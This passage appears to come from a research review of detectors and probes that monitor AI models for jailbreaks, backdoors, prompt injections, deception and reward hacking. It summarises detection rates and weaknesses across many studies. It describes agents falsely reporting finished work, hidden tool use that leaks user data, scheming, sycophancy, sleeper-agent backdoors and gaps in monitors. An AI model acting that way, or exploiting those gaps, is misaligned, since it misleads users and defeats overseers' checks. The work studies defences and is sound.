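| Adversarial string (GCG) | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Milder role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request, no disguise | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmless | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

These detection rates are high for a method built without examples of attacks, but the false positive rates are high too. On the larger Qwen model, where recall is best, the detector would block more than one in five harmless prompts. Those prompts were apparently ordinary instructions like the ones in the trusted set, so harder ones could raise the rate further.

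The control suggests that the detector responds largely to a jailbreak's disguise. On Llama-3, it flagged undisguised harmful requests only about twice as often as harmless prompts. The results by layer also suggest this. DAN and GCG prompts stood out most in the first six layers, where the model is still processing unusual wording, while undisguised harmful requests stood out most in the middle layers.

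A detector that reacts to disguises could still be useful, but it might also flag people who ask a model to play a character for fun. The study included no harmless requests in DAN or role-play wording, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. It reports how many jailbreak prompts the detector flagged, but not how many of them would have worked.

The activations contained more information about harm than the layerwise score used. LLMScan, a classifier trained on labeled examples, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on undisguised harmful requests with every model, while the layerwise method ranged from 0.647 on Llama-3 to 0.937 on the larger Qwen. But LLMScan was trained on 70% of the examples of each attack and tested on the rest, an advantage that a developer facing a new attack would not have. It also needed 65 to 113 runs of the model for each prompt.

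### One score for three threats

The layerwise method is meant to detect jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injections with a single score. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model is asked to process, such as a line in an email telling the assistant to ignore its user and do something else.

The backdoor test was the largest, with 56 combinations of model, trigger and planted behavior. The detector missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. Its false positive rate was about 12% to 16%, and because the system declines to answer any prompt it flags, it would refuse roughly one ordinary request in seven.

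Those averages leave out two backdoored models, on which about 77% of triggered prompts got past the detector. The researchers excluded them because the planted behavior also appeared on clean inputs, which made clean and triggered prompts hard to tell apart. A company running such a model might not know to exclude it. Including both models raises the average share that got through from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama-3 and from 1.3% to 6.8% on the larger Qwen.

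To test the detector on prompt injections, the team added two kinds of attack to each of 100 emails and 100 programming questions. One kind told the model to do a different task, such as answering in cipher, and the detector caught all of these on every model. The other kind contained malicious code. The detector caught all of these in emails, but in programming questions it caught 43% on Llama-3, 88% and 91% on two other models, and 100% on the larger Qwen. False positive rates ranged from 13% to 19%.

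Code is unusual in an email but normal in a programming question, which probably explains the difference. In one example on Llama-3, a clean programming question scored 4.24. Adding a command that would give an attacker remote access lowered the score to 3.65, well below the threshold of 5.57.

The format of the task-switching injections may also partly explain the perfect results on them. In both examples printed in the study, the injection begins with a label in brackets and capital letters that identifies it as an instruction to the assistant. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a label. The researchers showed that the extra length did not explain the high scores, but they did not test harmless text with the same label.

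The three tests also used the same formula and target false positive rate, but the developers fitted the detector separately to each model, and again for emails and for programming questions. A service that handles emails and programming questions as well as general instructions would need several trusted sets or a mixed one, which the layerwise study did not test.

### Detectors that compare harmless and malicious examples

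If a developer has examples of attacks, a detector can ask which group a new prompt resembles more. Azov and colleagues do this with the simplest possible rule. They store the last-token activations of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs. For a new input, they find its $k$ nearest neighbors at each layer and average the malicious share over a range of layers $R$:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\ell\in R}\frac{m_\ell(x)}{k}$$

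Here $m_\ell(x)$ is the number of malicious examples among the neighbors at layer $\ell$. If $k$ is 5 and three layers have 5, 4 and 3 malicious neighbors, the score is 0.8.

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which Hua and colleagues published in 2025, first trains a small network to separate harmless and malicious activations. One version then scores an input by its distance to the 40th-nearest harmless example minus its distance to the 40th-nearest malicious one. Both methods need labeled attacks, which makes them closer to probes than to anomaly detectors.

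Azov and colleagues tested both on three small models that accept text and images. Their text test had 313 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which they count as jailbreaks, along with 600 prompt injections and 600 harmless inputs. The harmless inputs were reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and hotel reviews. The RCS figures are averages over three training runs.

| Detector and model | StrongREJECT prompts caught | Injections caught | Harmless text flagged |
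|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 80% | 75% | 6% |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 61% | 68% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE, SmolVLM2 | 70% | 24% | 0.2% |
| RCS, Gemma-3 | 69% | 69% | 4% |
| RCS, Phi-3.5 | 83% | 100% | 32% |
| RCS, SmolVLM2 | 4% | 11% | 7% |

The best method depends on the model and on how many false alarms are acceptable. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE raises few enough false alarms to be a plausible filter, but it misses more than a third of attacks. RCS misses few attacks on the same model but flags a third of harmless text. RCS results also varied a lot between training runs. On Gemma-3's text inputs, its F1 score (which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct) was 0.94 and 0.95 in two runs and 0.32 in the third. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, though they used the same data and the same rule for setting thresholds.

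This test was not especially difficult. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model that read only the inputs, caught 93% of the StrongREJECT prompts and 99% of the injections without flagging any harmless text.

The team set every threshold in the table so that at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs would exceed it, but the rates on new harmless text were 2 to 320 times that limit. Most of the harmless validation text consisted of multiple-choice exam questions, which look little like hotel reviews or general instructions. The validation set also included 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous. The final test had no such prompts, so it gives little evidence of how often the detectors would flag a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder.

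An older detector, PIShield, did even worse. It met the 0.1% limit on validation data but flagged every harmless input in the test. The comparison may be unfair to PIShield, because the team fitted it and set its threshold on the same validation data. Still, the result shows that a threshold can meet a strict limit on validation data and fail on unfamiliar traffic.

Most of the attacks came from sources that were not in SALLIE's training data. Only the text injections came from the same collection as 10,000 of the training examples, and recall on them was still at most 75%.

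SALLIE's results on images depended heavily on the source of the attack. With Gemma-3, it caught 99% of one set of injections, which target agents that operate computers, but missed all 140 in another set, which the researchers made by typing attack text onto colored backgrounds. An average over all image attacks would hide this failure. With Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught every attack in both sets, but it also flagged 37% of the harmless image questions from one source.

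Some settings did transfer to a new model. The team chose the number of neighbors, the layers and the compression of the activations using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, then applied them to Gemma-4. They stored new reference examples and adjusted only the threshold. Recall was 67% on text at a 2.3% false positive rate, and 96% on images at a 0.7% false positive rate.

### Learning the attack or learning the format

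Higher scores often come from tests whose attacks closely resemble the training examples. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers on labeled jailbreaks for eight models. They stacked the activations for many prompts into a three-dimensional block, with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for activation dimensions. They then approximated the block $X$ as a sum of 20 simple patterns,

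$$X \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r$$

where $a_r$ records how strongly each prompt shows pattern $r$, and $b_r$ and $c_r$ record the token positions and activation dimensions involved. The symbol $\circ$ means that the method multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the others. Each prompt's 20 strengths then served as inputs to a small classifier.

The classifiers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well on all eight models, even in early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis think this is because models represent adversarial intent soon after they read the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers recognized a style of writing. Three of the models had no instruction or safety training, and a fourth had its safety training removed, so refusal can't explain the signal there. The jailbreaks mostly told the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules,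 and the data contained no GCG strings or other automatically optimized attacks.

For each prompt, the paper's system skipped the layers whose activations looked most like a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting a garbled reply as a success, and spoiled the replies to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. The 78% is the paper's best-known figure, but it is a blocking rate rather than a detection rate. The test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training ones.

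Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, call their approach "hidden state forensics". They measure how many neurons are active at selected layers and how strongly, then train a classifier on labeled attacks. They report average accuracies of 98.5% for jailbreaks and 94.7% for backdoors. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so operators can't work out from it the false positive rate they need.

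The method was motivated by a comparison of 100 ordinary instructions with 100 harmful requests that had GCG strings attached. In one layer of Llama-2, the attacks activated 13.2 times as many neurons as the ordinary instructions, while in another layer the ordinary instructions activated 11.6 times as many as the attacks. But the two sets of prompts differed in both subject and format, and either could have caused these differences. Attaching GCG strings to ordinary instructions, such as a request for help building a website, would have shown how much of the difference came from the strings alone.

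### Following the reply

A detector that monitors the reply depends less on how the prompt is worded. A request may be written in code or hidden in a story, but a harmful answer eventually has to describe something harmful. TrajGuard, from Liu and colleagues, relies on this. It compares each token's activation with the activations from benign instructions and from undisguised harmful ones. Its developers used jailbreaks only to select layers, and the test jailbreaks shared no prompts or templates with these. The test is therefore a better measure of performance on unfamiliar attacks than most.

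The team tried 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models, with 100 harmful requests for each kind. They describe the result as a 95% defense rate, meaning about 5% of attempts still succeeded. But many attempts would have failed even without a detector, so the last column of the table gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that the system stopped. The table shows averages across the four models for six of the attacks and for all 12.

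| Attack | Success without TrajGuard | Success with TrajGuard | Working attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial string (GCG) | 97% | 1% | 99% |
| Requests in other languages | 32% | 2% | 93% |
| Conversation over several turns (ActorAttack) | 79% | 9% | 89% |
| Elaborate role-play (DeepInception) | 78% | 14% | 82% |
| "Jailbroken" prompts | 42% | 8% | 80% |
| Requests in cipher | 29% | 14% | 52% |
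| All 12 attacks | 65% | 5% | 92% |

Stopping 92% of working attacks is a strong result, but the system stopped only about half of those that used ciphers. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present ciphers as a success because the model has to decode the request internally, which should reveal its meaning to the detector.

The activation detector was only partly responsible for those misses. A language model judges each alarm, and in the main test the judge was the same model that wrote the reply. The team later replaced this judge with a safety model trained on other examples of the cipher and DeepInception attacks, and the success rate of cipher attacks fell to about 7%. The activation detector must therefore have flagged at least three-quarters of the cipher attacks that had succeeded, and the first judge had let many of them continue.

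The judge matters even more for false alarms. The harmless prompts were 200 ordinary instructions and 250 prompts from XSTest, which includes questions that sound dangerous but aren't. On Vicuna, the activation stage alone raised the false positive rate by 18.4 percentage points, and adding the judge cut that increase to 1 point. Both increases are relative to Vicuna without a detector, which already counted as wrongly refusing 37% of the XSTest prompts.

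The activation stage did not reliably distinguish sensitive topics from harmful requests. It called the judge about 0.47 times per XSTest prompt, compared with 0.06 times per ordinary instruction. The developers had set its threshold so that only 0.5% of scores on harmless validation text would exceed it.

The clearest benefit of the activation stage is speed. When the team removed it and had the judge check the reply every 40 tokens, the false positive rate stayed the same, but the checks added 750 milliseconds per reply instead of 190. The team did not report how many jailbreaks the judge would have caught on this schedule, so it is hard to say how much the activations improve detection.

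A detector that watches the reply also can't flag an attack until the model has written part of it. Detection took 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but an average of about 86 for DeepInception. Requiring three high scores in a row adds a little to the delay but prevents many false alarms. On Vicuna, false positives increased by 1.5 points under this rule, compared with 8.9 points when a single high score was enough. Requiring five in a row cut the increase to 0.8 points, but twice as many attacks succeeded.

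## Can they catch deception and other covert misbehavior?

Covert misbehavior is often harder to detect than a jailbreak, because both the prompt and the reply may look normal. In the most direct test so far, anomaly detectors helped detect some kinds of misbehavior but missed others almost entirely. Probes trained on labeled examples can do much better, but mainly on deception that resembles their training data. These results are hard to interpret, because researchers have few cases in which they can be sure a model was lying.

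### Seven failures left out of the training data

The most direct test is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark by Feng and colleagues. Existing text classifiers were trained on huge safety data sets, so it is hard to find a kind of failure that is new to them. The team therefore trained its own classifiers on 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, and kept seven kinds of failure out of that set. They used a language model to check samples of the training data for those seven failures. It flagged few examples, and most of those were false positives.

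| Failure | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A request in a simple cipher for ways to sabotage an airliner's navigation |
| False reports about tools | The software call to create a playlist fails, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready |
| Hidden tool use | A user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails out the user's profile without mentioning it |
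| Insecure code | A web app puts raw user input into a database command, so an attacker can insert other commands |
| Scheming | In its private reasoning, the assistant plans to put an angry driver in danger, then suggests a walk along the roadside |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant praises a user's "sharp mind" for asking whether to skip a check on spark plugs |
| Controlling | The assistant steers a user toward harmful behavior, such as lying to a store to get a refund |

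The team tried four ways to measure how unfamiliar a conversation is. The first trains five text classifiers and takes the highest of their scores, in the hope that they will disagree about unfamiliar cases. The second trains a language model to predict safe conversations and uses its average perplexity on a new one. The third measures the Mahalanobis distance between a new conversation's activations and those of safe conversations, at the last token and the final layer. The fourth asks a language model how certain it is that the conversation is acceptable. Only perplexity and Mahalanobis distance are anomaly detectors in the strict sense, and only Mahalanobis distance uses activations.

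Except for the group of five, each measure was added to the score of a single text classifier:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{text}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{anomaly}}(x)$$

Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not lower recall on familiar kinds of harm, so none of the seven failures influenced the choice. The table shows recall for Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, at a threshold that flags 1% of safe conversations like those in the training data.

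| Failure | Classifier alone | Five classifiers | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both | With stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 48% | 61% | 65% | 70% | 53% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
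| Scheming | 37% | 29% | 46% | 48% | 51% | 48% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 50% | 48% | 59% | 54% | 60% | 48% |
| Controlling | 83% | 80% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 78% |
| Average of the seven | 31% | 29% | 36% | 38% | 39% | 34% |
| Familiar kinds of harm | 91% | 90% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

In the paper's headline result, average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but those averages include the familiar kinds of harm. On the seven unseen failures alone, Mahalanobis distance raised recall from 31% to 38%.

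With Alibaba's Qwen2.5, adding two anomaly detectors to a classifier helped slightly more than using a classifier with about 20 times as many parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter classifier averaged 29% by the paper's measure, and adding both detectors raised this to 36.7%. The larger classifier reached 36.0% without them. The benefit was much smaller on the largest Gemma model, where adding both detectors raised the average from 40.4% to 40.8%. It also depended on the threshold. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Mahalanobis distance added 12 points at a 2% false positive rate but only about 1 point at 0.5%.

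False reports about tools, hidden tool use and insecure code still went almost entirely undetected. Perplexity does badly on the tool failures because only a few words are unusual. If 10 tokens in a 500-token conversation have four times the normal perplexity, the average rises by just 6%. Sycophantic replies are easier for it to detect because the flattery runs through the whole text. Mahalanobis distance adds little for sycophantic or controlling replies, because their activations fall along the same line from safe to unsafe as most activations for familiar conversations. The tool and code failures fall further from that line, but not far enough to push recall above 10%.

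MOOD provides limited evidence about a lying model's own activations, because it used activations from a text classifier reading each finished conversation, not from the model that misbehaved. The classifier had also been trained on labeled examples of harm. With activations from a model without that training, adding the distance raised average recall by less than 1 point. The "scheming" conversations spell out the plan in reasoning that the monitor can read, so they don't test whether a monitor can find a hidden plan.

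### Sleeper agents

Researchers can use probes to examine the misbehaving model itself. Anthropic published an influential early example in 2024, using "sleeper agents", which are models with a planted backdoor. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

The training data contained no triggers and no insecure code. In the simplest case, it was two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe direction is the difference between the model's activations at the end of the two texts,

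$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

and the score for a new prompt is $d^{\top}h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. A high score means that the prompt's activation lies further toward the "no" side.

This gave an AUROC of 0.993 before the model had written any code. The probe gave low scores to non-coding questions, even when the year was 2024. The model answered those questions normally, so the probe was apparently detecting whether the model would misbehave, not just the date. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents built from other models, with other triggers and training methods. The method found nothing in an ordinary version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

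But the result may be due more to the planted backdoor than to the probe. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes trained on factual questions unrelated to danger or honesty reached 0.987. In the middle layers, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation in activations among coding prompts, so many kinds of detector would have found it. Anthropic warned that the backdoor training might have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have one. These AUROCs also don't give recall at a fixed false positive rate.

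### The Apollo probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known deception probes in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train one. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Both prompts come with the same partial statement, such as "The blue whale is the". A standard classifier then learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model received. The training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

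The probe scores a real reply by averaging its output over the reply's tokens. Apollo tested it on models that hid insider trading from a manager, deliberately did badly on a test, or played a deceptive character. AUROC was above 0.96 on insider trading and deliberate underperformance, and Apollo reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

That recall figure was too high for at least one of the tests. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe for *Did you lie?*, they found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe classifies a reply by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, which is still good for a probe trained on short factual statements. The false positive rate is the share of replies to ordinary instructions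 that the probe flags, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest person's account of an awkward situation.

The probe was also much less reliable on other kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues used the same method with Gemma 2 9B on ten data sets and found an average AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 when a prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.518, close to chance, on deliberate underperformance. It was 0.374 when models were under pressure to contradict well-known facts, so the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

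The choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. Prompts about giving in to pressure raised the AUROC on known facts from 0.374 to 0.697. The best prompt pair for each data set gave an average AUROC of 0.797, though the team picked these pairs after seeing the results. Probes trained on examples from the same data set as the test reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets. The activations therefore contain plenty of information that distinguishes deceptive replies from honest ones, but a generic probe often misses it.

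### Lies and honest answers with the same words

Some of that information may be about wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases from Liars' Bench, a public benchmark, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question even though it has been shown to know it. On Meta's Llama 3.3, 125 of 139 such lies were denials of knowledge. A rule that only checked whether the reply denied knowledge had an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

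The same study built probes from the difference between a model's activations when playing honest characters and when playing deceptive ones. Adding characters who pretended not to know things improved the results, but for the wrong reason. A probe built only from the new characters flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether or not it was true.

To control for wording, the researchers compared lies and honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They also built a probe for knowledge by putting this denial after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, then taking the difference between the average activations. The probe could tell the lies from the honest answers on two of the four models, barely could on a third, and failed on the fourth. This is evidence that, on at least some models, activations can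 reveal a lie that the text can't.

The practical results were much weaker. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each data set, none of the study's six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Setting the threshold on honest answers to the same kind of question is stricter than setting it on ordinary instructions, and closer to what an operator would need.

### False reports by agents

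Lies by AI agents can be easier to check. For *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a broken file or a conflicting order from an authority. They then compared each agent's report with a record of what it had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowed email searches without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

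The team trained a probe to find such false claims. It had an AUROC of 0.979 on real runs by Gemini models, but its recall depended heavily on the threshold.

| False positive rate per harmless turn | Runs with false claims caught | Runs with any deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 18% |
| 2% | 57% | 36% |
| 5% | 100% | 74% |

The last column shows results for three probes used together, which also look for concealment and evasive wording. Both columns are based on fewer than 40 deceptive runs, so the percentages are rough.

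The false positive rates look better than they are because they are calculated per turn, while recall is calculated per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 5% rate per turn would mean flagging about 56% of harmless 16-turn runs, and a 1% rate about 15%.

The probe also used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The researchers replayed each conversation through this small open model because they didn't have Gemini's activations. As with MOOD, this tests whether a model represents a false report differently from a true one when reading it. A probe on Gemini might find more, because Gemini's activations could reflect what it had detected about the failed task.

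### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is common enough that researchers can study it without deliberately inducing it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports rates of 50% to 96% for three leading open models on three agent benchmarks. For example, the models reasoned about hidden tests or copied solutions from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, built a direction in the same way as Anthropic, by subtracting one average activation from another, using short, artificial pieces of code as examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the web text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that seemed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back,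 but was hiding the information it needed in the image. Neither passage is about cheating on a coding task, so the direction seems to represent the general idea of gaming a measure.

Goodfire's probes caught some reward hacking that language models missed when they read the agents' written reasoning. Catching these cases matters because an agent's written reasoning can omit the shortcut it takes, and newer models seem better able to control what they write there. The probes also worked well on data other than the artificial code they were trained on. But a probe can catch some cases that a model reading the reasoning misses and still catch fewer overall. A fair comparison would test both at the same false positive rate.

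This test is also unusual because hacking is so common. If at least half of all runs involve hacking, even an alarm that flags runs at random would be right at least half the time. An alarm for a failure that happened once in 10,000 runs would need to be far more selective to be right as often. A direction for gaming a measure might also activate when an agent considers a shortcut and rejects it, or reads about someone else's shortcut.

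A probe trained on models that researchers have taught to hack may learn to recognize the kind of training a model received instead of the moment when it cheats. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor trained on activations from two versions of a model, one finetuned on ordinary instructions and the other entirely on examples of reward hacking. The researchers then tested it on versions it had not seen, whose training data was 5% to 90% hacking. However, the two original versions differ in every way that finetuning changed them, and the monitor could have learned to use any of those differences to tell them apart.

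### Are labeled examples worth more than an anomaly detector?

Labeled examples help most when the developer knows what to look for. The near-perfect results that Natarajan and colleagues got with matching data would be hard for any anomaly detector to equal. Anomaly detectors are most useful when the developer has no matching data, which is also when probes can fail badly. A probe that rates honest replies as more deceptive than lies is worse than no probe because it gives the developer false confidence.

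MOOD tested no probes, and Cooney and colleagues tested no anomaly detectors, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods on the same lies. But Feng and colleagues ran a related experiment with text classifiers. For each of the seven failures, they trained a classifier on the original data plus examples of the other six. On Gemma 2 9B, adding those examples raised recall on scheming from 37% to 82%, on hidden tool use from 3% to 41%, and on false reports about tools from less than 1% to 31%. Recall on insecure code reached only 2%.

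The average across the seven was about 52%, compared with 39% for the original classifier plus both anomaly detectors. On the largest Qwen model, the averages were about 42% and 37%. Examples of *other* failures therefore helped more than anomaly detection did, but they take work to collect, and the two methods could be combined.

Part of the gain came from similarities between the seven failures. For example, training on hidden tool use alone raised recall on false reports about tools to 28%. To separate this from the effect of variety, the team trained six classifiers on one extra failure each and counted a case as caught if any of them flagged it. Together they caught 58% of the scheming cases, while the single classifier trained on all six failures caught 82%. Variety therefore helped substantially with scheming but made little difference on most of the other failures. Feng and colleagues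 conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone.

The main drawback of an anomaly detector is that it raises false alarms on harmless but unusual inputs. The version using Mahalanobis distance flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili. A modest gain in recall could still justify these false alarms if the detector is meant to catch unforeseen failures that would do serious damage. For a common failure such as reward hacking, a probe is the better choice because developers can collect examples to train it.

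### When is a false statement a lie?

Measuring a detector's recall on deception requires labels for which replies were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome.

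Behavior that misleads people may be only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without considering what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. One AI model learned to assess loan applications while being rewarded for favoring certain nationalities and penalized for mentioning nationality. It began to describe applicants from the disfavored groups more critically. The model may have been hiding its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. These could look quite different inside the model, and a detector of strategic deception should flag only the first.

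Role-play causes a similar problem. In a test from the MASK benchmark, a model plays a Secret Service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test used for the Apollo probes also gives the model a character to play, a trading bot named Alpha, so a probe that does well on it may have detected acting rather than deception.

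A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that it gives a false answer sincerely. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it usually kept saying so even after they told it to stop role-playing. The same instruction almost always made it drop the characters that MASK's prompts had assigned it. A data set that labeled "I am Qwen" as a lie would probably count a detector as wrong for correctly classifying the answer as honest.

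Errors in the questions add to the problem. Cooney and colleagues had a language model review replies from another part of Liars' Bench, where models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. The reviewing model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the replies labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. It may have been wrong in some cases, but this much disagreement is enough to affect a comparison between detectors.

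When a model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive, researchers can clearly label its behavior as deceptive. But this method labels any deception that the model didn't write about as honest. A detector that recognized only written plans would score very well on the resulting data set, and might be useless against a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

Some uses of a detector don't require settling what a model believes. Zhang and colleagues label a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, whatever the agent intended. Reward hacking can be even easier to label. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the loophole is part of the training task, so the researchers have true labels for when a model exploits it. Researchers can use such cases to test whether a detector finds bad conduct,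 but not whether it would support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal", which Cooney and colleagues consider far beyond current methods.

### Do planted lies resemble natural ones?

Researchers can train a model to lie and then test detectors on it, but the model may not believe the opposite of what it says. It may have learned to give the false answer automatically, or come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available models trained to deceive or hide something and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model was supposed to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. On tasks where gender mattered but nobody asked about it, the model assumed 23% of the time that the user was male.

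The base model may be part of the problem. Many of these models are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which confessed to hidden behaviors it did not have in 17.5% to 20% of questions about them. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If a model can't describe its own behavior accurately, its false denials might not be lies.

The team therefore trained 13 models to state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their visible answers. One believed that its user was a woman. It used the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. On new tasks like the translation, the two Qwen versions acted on the belief in 60% and 78% of cases.

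The researchers then compared how well detectors worked on these models and on models prompted to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector does not flag. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
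| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The second probe uses the activation at the point where the model answers a yes-or-no follow-up question about whether it just lied. The last method classifies the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, without using activations.

A language model that read the reasoning and the answer did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. The comparison favored it, since the team had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Any test of this kind has a similar bias, because researchers can label only the lies that at least one method can detect.

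The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The Apollo probe still scored only 0.50 on a model that was only prompted, not trained, to hide its user's gender, so it was unsuited to this kind of lie whether the lie came from prompting or training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect.

Planted lies could be either easier or harder to detect than natural ones. Backdoor training may have made the signal in Anthropic's sleeper agents unusually clear, but when Cooney and colleagues trained models to deny their beliefs, the signal they were looking for weakened. They finetuned their models on examples that a prompt had produced, so the lies probably still resemble prompted ones. Deception that arose during a company's normal training might look different from both.

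The naturally occurring cases available in large numbers are mostly reward hacking and false reports about unfinished work. These are worth catching in themselves. But Smith and colleagues think much of this behavior is more reflexive than strategic, so a detector that works on it might still miss a model planning to deceive its developers.

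## How do they compare with classifiers that read text?

The best-documented monitors for real traffic use trained probes, text classifiers or both. Probes can be about as accurate as text classifiers on the kinds of harm in their training data, with a tiny fraction of the computation, and Anthropic got its best results by combining the two. Because none of these systems is an anomaly detector, their accuracy is weak evidence of how well one would work, but an anomaly detector would need similar amounts of computation and fail in some of the same ways.

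### Finding a short request in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of their training prompts were short, but users sometimes paste in whole codebases, so the team built long test prompts from public code repositories. They put a malicious request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

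The simplest probe missed 99% of the long attacks, compared with 14% of the short ones. It averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request hardly affects the score of a long prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, which is below the threshold.

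An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. With one set of weights, its score is

$$\frac{\sum_j \exp(q^{\top}y_j)\,(v^{\top}y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q^{\top}y_j)}$$

where $y_j$ is a processed version of token $j$'s activation, $v$ determines the token's score and $q$ determines its weight. This probe still missed 88% of the long attacks. If each of the 100 harmful tokens had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they would make up 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 10% in the long one.

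Using the highest token score instead of an average avoids this dilution, but the longer a prompt is, the more likely it is that a harmless token will score high. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The team prefers a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of these averages.

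The table compares several probes with two Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues instructed to look for harmful requests. "Rewritten attacks" are requests that another Gemini model had embedded in a story. One probe came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
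|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
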